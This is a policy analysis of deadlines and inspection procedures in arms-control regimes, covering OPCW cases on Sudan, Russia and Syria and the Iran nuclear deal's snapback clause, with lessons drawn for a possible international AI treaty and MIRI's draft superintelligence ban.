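France 24 reported in autumn 2025 that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, eight days later. Five chemical weapons experts thought the attacks were consistent with chlorine barrel bombs. Kimball adds that only the army had aircraft capable of such attacks. France 24 traced chlorine to an Indian exporter, which said the Sudanese importer had promised to use it only to treat drinking water. The import alone proves little, because about 17 million people in Sudan lack safe water.

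Newspaper investigations in September 2026 went further. According to the summary in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026), the *Washington Post* described documents pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them. More than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts found the material credible, but said that only access to the sites, witnesses and physical evidence could establish what the programme was.

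The newspaper got the documents from unnamed security officials in the Middle East. Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the Rapid Support Forces, partly through Chad, so it has reason to distrust both the leak and one of the governments that sent it questions. The documents could still be genuine, and inspectors would be better able than journalists to check.

A team of former OPCW officials produced a more cautious report, which Euronews published on 9 September. The team interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft and barrel-like objects over the refinery, and about 20 workers having trouble breathing afterwards. The team found the accounts credible and consistent but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. It noted, two years after the attack, that records from the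 refinery's clinic could help "if preserved".

Evidence from a workshop might last longer and be easier to judge. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that photographs seemed to show gas canisters adapted as munitions. Making something intended to disperse a toxic gas would itself break the Convention, he said, so inspectors who found filled munitions would know what the chlorine was for and would not have to prove an attack.

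### Calls for inspectors, but no request

In November 2025 a Sudanese pro-democracy alliance demanded an OPCW investigation. Two of the former officials behind the Nairobi report said the OPCW and its members needed to start one. African non-governmental organisations meeting in Gambia in May 2026 urged Sudan to let OPCW teams in and answer the African states' questions, although Sudan had sent its replies almost a year earlier. The National's *African NGO forum urges Sudan to open sites to chemical weapons inspectors* (2026) reported a similar appeal that October.

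Most of these appeals did not specify a procedure. The National came closest in September 2026, when it described a challenge inspection as an option. The United States demanded access from Sudan and could have made access obligatory by requesting such an inspection. There is no sign that it or any other state did so. The OPCW told the newspaper that clarification was still under way and that it was ready to offer more support "should it be formally requested".

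The reasons for avoiding challenge inspections in Iran and Syria may apply here too, particularly the risk to secret sources. That risk should have fallen after the newspapers published so much of the material. An inspection during a civil war would also have been dangerous, and inspectors might not have been able to reach some sites.

Sudan could have invited the OPCW itself. Ukraine did so after an incident on its front line on 28 February 2025, and received the experts' report on 20 June, 112 days after the incident. Two laboratories confirmed that grenades from the site contained CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans in war. Ukraine wanted the facts on record and controlled the site where its investigators had collected the samples. An accused government has less reason to invite experts, though Sudan said in July 2026 that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in verifying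 the American allegations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

Sudan repeated at the Council's October session that it opposed any use of chemical weapons and would continue to cooperate (Sputnik's *苏丹重申恪守《禁止化学武器公约》* (2026)). On 23 November Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias as Director-General, told the Conference she was concerned about the reports. She had met Sudanese representatives and offered technical help with their national investigation. She also urged states with relevant information to share it with the Secretariat, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). The Russian agency's account mentions no formal step by member states other than the requests for clarification.

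Sudan told the same Conference that its committee had begun the measures needed to verify the allegations, as allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports. Sudan had announced the committee 18 months earlier.

### An accused state on the Council

The members elected Sudan to the Council in 2024, before the first American accusation, and it held its seat throughout these exchanges. Mauritania, Chad and Benin, the three states that had questioned Sudan, had no seats. They attended the July 2025 session as observers and, unlike Sudan, could not vote on the matter.

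Sudan's seat on the Council did not help it avoid the questions, because the Council has to pass them on. Sudan also could not have voted to stop a challenge inspection of its own territory, although the seat would have given it earlier warning of one.

Sudan's seat on the Council would matter more after an inspection, when Sudan could vote against a finding of breach. Its power to withhold consensus may also be one reason the Council only kept the matter open.

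The comparison with Russia suggests that the seat was not the main reason. Russia was on the Council in October 2021 and voted against the draft budget the day after it received the British questions. By 2026 it had lost its seat, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that it had failed to win election three times in a row. As an observer in March 2026, it still made statements, used its right of reply and had its notes circulated. The Council kept the Russian matter open, as it had Sudan's.

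On 24 November 2026 the Conference approved the African members of the Council whose terms begin in May 2027, and Sudan was not among them. Matiashe calls this a diplomatic setback. It may also reflect ordinary rotation, since Rwanda, which faced no such accusation, lost its seat too. Until May, Sudan can still take part in the Council's decisions on its own case.

### Which deadlines worked

The three rounds of questions give a fair test of the procedure's fixed periods.

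| Period in the Convention | Russia, October 2021 | Sudan, June 2025 | Russia, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours for the Council to pass on a question | Did not apply | 1 to 13 days, going by the documents' dates | Same day |
| 10 days for the state to answer | 2 days | At most 6 days after the forwarding note | At most 8 days |
| 60 days, after which a state can seek a special session without claiming urgency | Did not apply | Ended on 3 August 2025 for Mauritania | Ended on 4 May 2026 |

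The 10-day limit produced a document every time. The accused governments had good reason to meet it, because a denial was easy to issue and silence would have looked like guilt. The 60-day period had much less effect, and the OPCW report of March 2026 mentions no request for a special session on Sudan. The Conference held its regular November sessions anyway, so a special one might have added little.

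After Sudan replied, any further step depended on a government choosing to act. One member could have requested a challenge inspection, 65 members together could have called a special session, and any state with evidence could have given it to the Secretariat. If a member had requested a challenge inspection on 23 June 2025, the day the Council circulated Sudan's answers, the final report would have been due in early August on the slowest normal timetable, allowing a few days for travel. By 30 November 2026, 544 days had passed since Mauritania's request, enough time for a developer to complete 15 training runs of 35 days each, one after another.

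An AI treaty could close part of this gap by requiring its inspectors to assess every answer within a fixed time and publish whether it was sufficient. For a suspected training run, they could ask for specific records, such as power use and chip logs, because a government would find it harder to respond with counter-questions than if it were asked for a general explanation. If the answer fell short, another government would still have to request the inspection, unless the treaty let the inspectors start one themselves.

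## Deadlines set for states: late stockpile destruction and Syria's 90 days

Two deadlines under the Convention required much more work than answering a clarification request, which a government can do in an afternoon. States with chemical weapons had 10 years to destroy them. Russia, the United States and Libya missed that deadline even after an extension, and the OPCW made no finding of breach against them. In 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare weapons it had hidden, and Syria lost its vote after it failed to do so.

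### The stockpiles that outlasted the deadline

Article IV required the original members to finish destroying their chemical weapons by 29 April 2007, ten years after the Convention entered into force. A state that needed longer could ask the Conference for an extension, until 29 April 2012 at the latest.

Asada's *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) traces what happened to each stockpile. South Korea finished in July 2008 and India in March 2009, both within their extensions. Albania had only 16 tons, but its incinerator reportedly burned out. Albania told the Council two days before the 2007 deadline that it would be late, and finished that July without requesting an extension. Iraq joined the Convention after its first ten years, so special rules applied. In April 2012 three other states still had weapons to destroy.

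| State | Declared stockpile | Destroyed by the end of 2011 | Completion date the state gave in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 40,000 tons | 60% | December 2015 |
| United States | About 28,000 tons | 90% | September 2023 |
| Libya | About 1,400 tons | 51% of the most dangerous category, 40% of the next | December 2016 |

When the United States asked for its extension in April 2006, it said it did not expect to meet the 2012 deadline either. Libya stopped destroying its stockpile in February 2011 when a heating unit failed. UN sanctions then kept out parts for the plant, and a civil war began.

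### An arrangement in place of a finding

The Conference acted on 1 December 2011, 150 days before the deadline. Its decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), told the Director-General to report to the Council immediately after the deadline on whether the three states had met it. If they had not, several obligations would apply without another vote. Each state had to:

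- destroy the rest of its weapons "in the shortest time possible", at its own expense
- submit a detailed plan with a completion date that it chose itself
- report its progress at every regular Council session and every year to the Conference
- invite the Director-General and a Council delegation to visit its destruction plants.

The decision attributes any failure to meet the deadline to causes unrelated to the three states' commitment to destroying their weapons, and it does not describe such a failure as a breach.

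Members could not extend the deadline again, and a single vote against an amendment would have defeated it. They also could not yet suspend a state's rights under Article XII because, as Asada explains, the Council must first ask the state to correct the problem by a given date, and it had not done so. The Council also did not think Article XII was a workable option. The Conference instead relied on its general power to promote the treaty's aims.

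Iran objected that the American delay was "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and wanted that recorded in the decision. It also wanted the OPCW to report the matter to the United Nations, set a short deadline for destroying the remaining weapons and hold a special conference to review progress.

Iran had the better legal argument, because Article IV sets a date and makes no exception for states that try hard to meet it. Another clause gives the highest priority to public safety and the environment during destruction, but the American delegation did not explicitly rely on it, and Asada doubts that it overrides the deadline. He compares the arrangement with procedures in environmental treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, that let a state report itself if it expects to miss a target. The other members then try to bring it back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing.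 The members of those treaties adopted their procedures openly and for general use, but Asada, who took part in the last 18 months of the chemical weapons negotiations, recalls no discussion of anything similar.

As policy, the arrangement is easier to defend. Russia and the United States were already destroying their weapons under international inspection, and taking away their votes would not have sped up the work. Albania also finished late without a finding of breach, so the OPCW's leniency was not reserved for great powers. But letting states choose their own dates had mixed results. Russia finished in September 2017, nearly two years after the date it had given. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023, two months ahead of its own plan but 11 years after the treaty's deadline. That left no member with a declared stockpile.

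If an AI council told a government to stop a training run, the government would have much less excuse for missing the deadline, because it can shut down the chips within minutes. Missing it would look like refusal. Deleting a finished model is just as quick, although inspectors would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

The timing of the 2011 decision is worth copying, even if the decision was too lenient. Members agreed on the consequences months before the deadline, so the Director-General only had to determine whether states had met it. Agreement would probably have been harder after three governments had missed the deadline and were defending their records.

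### Three attacks and nobody to assign blame

A deadline for destroying weapons helps only with weapons that a state admits to having. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the chemicals it declared and shipped abroad in 2014 have all been destroyed, but its air force went on using other chemicals as weapons.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) describes three attacks on Ltamenah, a town in the Hama countryside. At about six in the morning on 24 March 2017, a military jet dropped a bomb containing the nerve agent sarin south of the town, affecting at least 16 people. The next afternoon, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the hospital roof, affecting at least 30. On 30 March, another jet dropped a second sarin bomb, affecting at least 60.

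The OPCW already had a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, which established whether someone had used chemical weapons but did not say who. It reported on the Ltamenah attacks in November 2017 and June 2018.

Article IX offered no good way to take the next step. Syria denied such attacks, so a clarification request would almost certainly have produced another denial within 10 days. A challenge inspection might have found sarin or empty bomb casings at an airbase, but its inspectors have only 84 hours at one site. Working out which aircraft dropped a particular bomb takes flight records, witnesses, munition fragments and a lot of time. No government requested a challenge inspection, even after the air strikes of 2018. The Convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged attack deals mainly with whether an attack took place, which the Fact-Finding Mission was already establishing.

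Until late 2017, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the United Nations identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. On 4 April 2017, five days after the last attack on Ltamenah, sarin was released on the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 26 October, 205 days later, the Mechanism concluded that Syria was responsible. Its mandate ended the following month, when Russia blocked a renewal in the Security Council. The Mechanism had not reported on Ltamenah by then.

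Governments that wanted attribution to continue therefore turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the Mechanism had not issued a report. The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

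### Where the time went

The table counts from 30 March 2017, the date of the last attack on Ltamenah.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since the last attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2017 | First fact-finding report | 217 | 217 |
| 13 June 2018 | Second fact-finding report | 223 | 440 |
| 27 June 2018 | The Conference orders the Secretariat to identify perpetrators | 14 | 454 |
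| 28 June 2019 | Date of the Secretariat's note on the new team | 366 | 820 |
| 8 April 2020 | The team reports that Syria's air force was responsible | 285 | 1,105 |
| 9 July 2020 | The Council gives Syria 90 days | 92 | 1,197 |
| 7 October 2020 | The 90 days end | 90 | 1,287 |
| 14 October 2020 | The Director-General reports that Syria has not complied | 7 | 1,294 |
| 21 April 2021 | The Conference suspends some of Syria's rights | 189 | 1,483 |
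| 9 July 2026 | The Council restores them | 1,905 | 3,388 |

The Council took only 92 of the 1,197 days between the last attack and its decision, or about 8%. Most of the remaining time went to establishing that the attacks had happened, creating a team to identify who was responsible, and completing that team's investigation.

If the team had existed from the start and had begun its 285 days of work as soon as the second fact-finding report came out, it would have reported on day

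440 + 285 = 725,

which is 380 days earlier. It might have saved still more by working alongside the Fact-Finding Mission. Khan Shaykhun suggests as much, though that attack attracted far more attention and the Mechanism may have had better evidence to work with.

Setting the investigators a tight deadline would have been riskier. Syria refused to cooperate with the team or give it access, and the team still had to persuade 28 governments with its report. If it had been required to publish after 30 days, it might have had to say that it did not know. An AI treaty could save more time by giving a permanent body the power to determine who is responsible for a prohibited training run, so that members do not have to create such a body during a dispute. Even so, 92 days is long enough to complete two 35-day training runs, with about three weeks left over.

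### The Council's 90 days

The team found "reasonable grounds to believe", short of certainty, that Syria's air force had carried out all three attacks. The Council adopted a decision in response on 9 July 2020, with 29 votes in favour, 3 against and 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). The decision needed 28 votes, so if two supporters had abstained, it would have failed with 27 in favour and 3 against.

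The Council asked Syria to do three things within 90 days. Syria had to declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. It also had to declare every chemical weapon it still possessed, including any chlorine not meant for a lawful purpose, and resolve all open questions about its original 2013 declaration.

The same decision gave the Director-General 100 days to report on whether Syria had complied. If he reported that it had not, the Council would recommend that the Conference take action under Article XII at its next session. Because the Council settled this recommendation in advance, it did not have to find 28 votes again in the autumn, when two governments could have changed the result by switching their positions.

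The Director-General wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to explain what the decision required and to offer help. He received no reply. His report, the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2* (2020), came out on day 97. It is less than two pages long and states that Syria had met none of the three demands.

The 90-day deadline could be so short because the first two demands were easy to check, since Syria either had or had not declared the sites and weapons. Russia and Sudan could satisfy the 10-day rule with counter-questions or a denial, but Syria could not have met the Council's demands that way. The third demand was less precise. The Secretariat has to judge whether an open question about a declaration has been resolved, and a government that wanted to appear cooperative could have kept sending documents for years.

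Syria's case also bears on whether the Council can find a state in breach. Dorn and Scott inferred that it can from its right to ask a state to correct a situation. The Council used that right against Syria in July 2020. The Conference went further in April 2021, when it decided that Syria's use of chemical weapons "by direct implication, establishes" that the country had failed to declare and destroy all of them. Neither body used a formula such as "Syria has violated Article I", but the Conference's decision, which came 1,483 days after the last attack, is in substance a finding of breach.

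The Conference adopted that decision by 87 votes to 15. Abstentions do not count in the Conference, so the decision needed two thirds of the 102 votes cast, or 68. Under the Council's rule, which counts the whole membership, it would have needed 129 of 193 votes and failed by 42. For an AI treaty, the choice between these rules could matter as much as any deadline, since many governments would probably rather abstain than condemn a powerful trading partner.

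The penalty was mild. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, run for a Council seat or serve as an officer of any OPCW body. It could still attend meetings and circulate documents, and it remained bound by all its obligations. This was the first such sanction the OPCW had imposed on a member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

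### Whether the team was lawful

Syria called the team "illegitimate" and rejected its report in form and content, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. Russia called the report flawed and untrustworthy. It has also argued that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, may decide who is to blame for an attack. China thought attributing attacks went beyond the OPCW's mandate. It complained in its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) that some states had "forcibly pushed" the 2018 decision through by a vote.

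Syria also accused the Fact-Finding Mission of bias, saying it investigated hastily when someone accused the government but stalled when the government reported attacks by terrorists. This complaint is about how investigators work, and it could be partly true without making attribution unlawful.

The legal objection has more force. Under the Convention, inspectors report facts and the Council considers them, and no clause requires the Secretariat to name a culprit. If attribution is a new power, a majority vote cannot create it. Members would have needed an amendment, which Syria or Russia could have blocked alone. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program* defends the team but concedes that its work falls outside the original 1997 mandate. It argues that member states voted for the work in 2018 and that the ban needs it. This explains why the team is useful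 but does not fully answer the objection.

A stronger reply is that Article VIII lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the scope of the Convention, which plainly includes the use of chemical weapons. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization considered this power in 2003, after the Conference had dismissed the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani. Asada notes that the tribunal set the dismissal aside because Bustani had not received a fair procedure, but accepted that the Conference has "a broad competence" to examine problems under the treaty. The rules for investigating an alleged attack also require inspectors to report any information that might help identify where the weapons came from, and the 2018 decision uses similar language.

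The team also reports only factual conclusions, including who flew the aircraft, and punishes nobody. The Council and the Conference decide how to respond. The European Union (2020) said that the Council had drafted its July decision carefully and in accordance with the Convention, and the legal basis cited in the decision does follow the steps of Articles VIII and XII. On balance the team looks lawful, although the treaty could have made this much clearer.

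The dispute still did harm. Trapp writes that the OPCW's procedures for compliance problems worked well until chemical weapons were used in Syria. After that and the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the Council and the Conference split into opposing camps. The nine abstentions in July 2020 may partly reflect doubts about the team rather than the evidence. A government that has ratified a treaty will find it harder to dismiss investigators as illegitimate if the treaty's original text gives them the power to say who was responsible.

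### Rights restored before Syria met the demands

Syria still had not met any of the three demands when President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. By then, Syria had been without its OPCW votes for more than three and a half years, which had apparently put little pressure on Assad.

The new authorities let inspectors in. In an October 2025 decision, the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council welcomed the chance to work with Syria "after more than 11 years of obstruction" under the old government. According to the Director-General's May 2026 report, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but the Secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Its teams had visited more than 20 sites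 and received thousands of pages of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

The cooperation did not satisfy the conditions set in 2021. Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures the Council had demanded in 2020. By late May 2026 it had completed none of them, and 19 of the Secretariat's 26 questions about the 2013 declaration were still open. A government that had inherited a secret programme and incomplete records of it could have spent years trying to meet the conditions.

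The Conference got around this on 28 November 2025 by allowing the Council to restore Syria's rights by "taking into account any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria corrected its declaration on 15 June 2026, adding facilities, munitions and storage sites. This was 2,077 days after the 90-day deadline. On 9 July the Council restored the rights by consensus, six years to the day after it had set the deadline. DW reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". Qatar had proposed the decision. Eyon (2026) writes in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, an article for Syria's state news agency, that no draft in the OPCW's history had attracted more co-sponsors.

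The Council restored Syria's rights while most of the questions were unresolved, which could be criticized as giving up its leverage too early. But losing its vote had not changed the previous government's behavior, and the new government was already opening sites and handing over files. Syria must still declare and destroy its weapons, and the investigations into who ordered the attacks continue. On the day it restored the rights, the Council also approved a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and arrangements for inspecting storage sites there and in Homs.

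## The Iran nuclear deal: deadlines with an automatic result

Syria lost its vote in the OPCW only after majorities in both the Council and the Conference voted against it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a far heavier penalty to be reimposed without a vote to approve it.

Iran concluded the deal on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the others agreed to lift sanctions. Six days later the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which has the deal's text attached. The eight participants had one vote each in a Joint Commission that handled disputes.

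### Access within 24 days

The deal's access rule covers places that Iran has not declared. If the IAEA suspects hidden nuclear work at such a place, it first gives Iran its reasons and asks for an explanation. That exchange has no time limit. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the agency can request access in writing, and the deadlines start from that request.

Iran and the agency then have 14 days to agree on a visit, or on some other way of settling the concern that Iran may propose. If they fail, the Joint Commission has 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, either by consensus or with five votes out of eight. Iran has 3 more days to do it:

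14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days.

The Commission must meet within three days of a request and needs no quorum, so members cannot delay a decision by staying away. In 2015 France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had exactly the five votes they needed to overrule Iran, Russia and China.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, which cut the Western votes to four. After that, a decision Iran opposed needed support from Russia or China. The access rule has no default outcome if fewer than five members vote in favor, so a dissatisfied government would have had to start a formal dispute. The Commission could also advise something less than a visit.

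Unlike the OPCW's Secretariat, the IAEA could start this procedure itself. But 24 days is much longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention's five days or so. If inspectors asked to see a data centre on the first day of a 35-day training run, they might get in with 11 days of the run left. If they first spent two weeks asking for explanations, the run would be over before they got in.

### How the sanctions clause worked

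Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions that the Security Council had imposed on Iran in earlier resolutions. Under the Council's ordinary rules, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Under those rules, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions.

The "snapback" clause avoided this by changing what the Council had to vote on. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution, six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

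A veto could therefore only help the sanctions return. Even if fourteen members of the Security Council had voted to keep the sanctions lifted, a single veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States would have brought them back. This rule favours action even more than the rule on challenge inspections, which 31 members of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to stop.

The complaining state could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem was solved. Contracts signed before the sanctions returned were exempt from retroactive penalties, as long as they complied with the deal and the resolutions.

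Before going to the Council, a complaining state was supposed to use the deal's own dispute procedure. This gave the Joint Commission 15 days and foreign ministers another 15. A three-member advisory board could examine the issue alongside the ministers or in their place, and the Commission then had 5 days to consider its opinion. Without extensions, the longest route from complaint to sanctions took

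15 + 15 + 5 + 30 = 65 days.

The resolution also had an expiry date, 18 October 2025. If nobody had used the clause by then, the clause and the resolution's remaining restrictions would end for good. A government in the deal therefore had to give notice in time for the sanctions to return, although the Council did not have to act after that.

### The notice of August 2025

In May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, Iran announced that it would stop meeting some of its commitments. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), from France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), describes the results, citing the IAEA's reports. The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, enriched to no more than 3.67%. By May 2025 Iran had 8,413 kilograms, about 28 times the limit, and had enriched some of it to 60%. Because the limits are numbers, as a compute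 threshold would be, governments could easily see that Iran had exceeded them.

The three governments had started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. The participants soon agreed to extend its deadlines, and negotiations went on for years. According to the German Foreign Office, the three offered in July 2025 to postpone the clause's expiry once if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to IAEA inspectors and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium.

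France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the Security Council their notice on 28 August 2025, 2,053 days after starting a dispute procedure that was supposed to take 35 days. Resolution 2231 was due to expire 51 days later.

| Date | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | The E3 notify the Security Council | 0 |
| 8 September | South Korea, as the Council's president, proposes a resolution to keep sanctions lifted | 11 |
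| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA sign an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation | 12 |
| 19 September | The resolution fails with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions | 22 |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months fails by the same numbers | 29 |
| 27 September, midnight GMT | UN sanctions return | 30 |
| 18 October | The resolution's original expiry date | 51 |
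| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto the renewal of the panel monitoring the sanctions | 385 |

South Korea proposed the resolution because it was the Security Council's president and the rules required the president to act, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea abstained from the vote. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

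The nine members that voted against had far more votes than they needed under the clause. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

The 30 days also gave both sides a reason to bargain. The approaching deadline probably encouraged Iran to sign the Cairo agreement, which covered all of its nuclear facilities, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed that June. France told the Council that Iran still had not resumed cooperation or disclosed where its 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Russian and Chinese proposal would have moved the expiry date to 18 April 2026. Slovenia objected that any extension should have precise conditions, which this one lacked.

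### Whether the notice was valid

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said on the day of the notice that the notice violated the deal's dispute procedure. Iran also denied having breached the deal at all. Russia argued that the three European governments were themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance.

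The British representative replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a state in the deal. In their notice, the E3 also said that they had used the dispute procedure and that its coordinator had confirmed this in January 2020.

The E3 have the better case on procedure. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" states to use the dispute procedure first, and the 30 days start when a state gives notice of what it believes is a breach. Under the deal, a complaining state is expected to describe its efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the E3 did so at length in their notice.

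The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is harder to dismiss as a matter of fairness, because Iran had lost much of what it was promised before it broke its side of the deal. But under the resolution, the right to send a notice does not depend on the sender's own record. The United States also relied on the resolution's wording when it tried to use the clause in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant, but the sanctions did not return that time. A treaty with such a clause should therefore specify whether a state that has left can still use it.

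China made another objection in June 2026, when its representative said, according to the United Nations, that the Security Council "has never reached a consensus" on whether the clause had been used. That is true, but the clause was written so that it would not require consensus.

Russia and China also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which took the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. Under its terms, the resolution does not expire if the earlier sanctions have come back, so this argument depends on the notice being invalid. In mid-2026 Russia forced a vote on whether the Council could discuss the matter. Russia lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. It could not veto the result because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

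### Sanctions without monitors

The first steps after the deadline were quick. Iran Watch (2025) records that the UN reissued its list of sanctioned people and companies on 28 September 2025 and that the European Union soon issued the rules its members needed to apply the sanctions. These sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

Enforcement at the UN then stalled because the next steps needed agreement. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions must report every 90 days, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), but its members could not agree on a chair. The dispute also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In March 2026 the United States, then the Council's president, took on the chair's functions and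 drafted a report.

The expert panel meant to investigate violations never started work. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that its appointment required consensus. The Secretary-General had proposed experts, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate that 11 members supported. The clause had prevented them from using a veto to block the sanctions' return, but it did not stop them from vetoing the renewal. According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, the committee has no fixed term, so it needed no renewal.

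The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) describes a possible substitute for the UN experts. After a Russian veto ended similar monitoring for North Korea in 2024, Western governments helped set up their own team, and they could do the same for Iran. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have little reason to accept it as impartial.

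Other states have complied unevenly. According to VOA, the United States says Russia violated the restored sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Russia does not recognise the sanctions, so it has no reason to regard such a sale as unlawful.

Iran has not returned to the deal's limits either. It had warned in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. The IAEA's knowledge of the programme deteriorated further when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A senior UN official told the Council in mid-2026 that the agency had lost track of material and equipment at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. The war makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions, but they had not restored inspections by mid-2026.

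### What an automatic penalty costs

The penalty took effect on the date set by the clause, even though two permanent members of the Security Council objected. This was possible because the clause set a deadline for the penalty and required no finding of breach, a step for which the Chemical Weapons Convention has no deadline. The Council never had to decide whether Iran had broken the deal, because it was enough that three governments believed it had.

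That makes the procedure fast but gives the accused state little protection. The complaining state judges its own complaint, and if it has a veto, no majority can overrule it. The penalty also does not vary with the size of the breach. A state that exceeded a limit by 5% could, in principle, face the same six resolutions as one that exceeded it 28 times over, if someone called the excess significant.

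The clause was also one-sided. Iran could complain about the other parties, but the only automatic result of a notice to the Council was sanctions on Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it faced no automatic penalty, and Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. Russia and China could accept the clause in 2015 partly because nobody could use it against them. Resolution 2231 provides that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state.

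An AI treaty would have to bind the countries with the most computing power, including the United States and China. Neither is likely to accept a penalty that its rival could trigger by sending a letter. They might accept one that depended on a report by the inspectors, as the OPCW's 2020 decision on Syria tied the next step to a report by the Director-General. This would be fairer, but it would give the accused state a strong reason to obstruct the inspectors and prevent them from completing their report.

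The stalled panel suggests that a treaty with an automatic penalty should also settle in advance who monitors the penalty. For example, the treaty could create a permanent panel and let the head of the inspectorate fill any seat that governments leave empty for 30 days.

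## Draft AI agreements that include challenge inspections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a treaty to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortens several of the deadlines. MIRI has published two versions, which differ greatly on who can send inspectors.

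### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It copies the structure and names of the OPCW's three bodies, giving its International Superintelligence Agency a Conference of all members, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the Conference fills the other ten by electing members from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto. A challenge inspection needs eight votes, a majority of the council.

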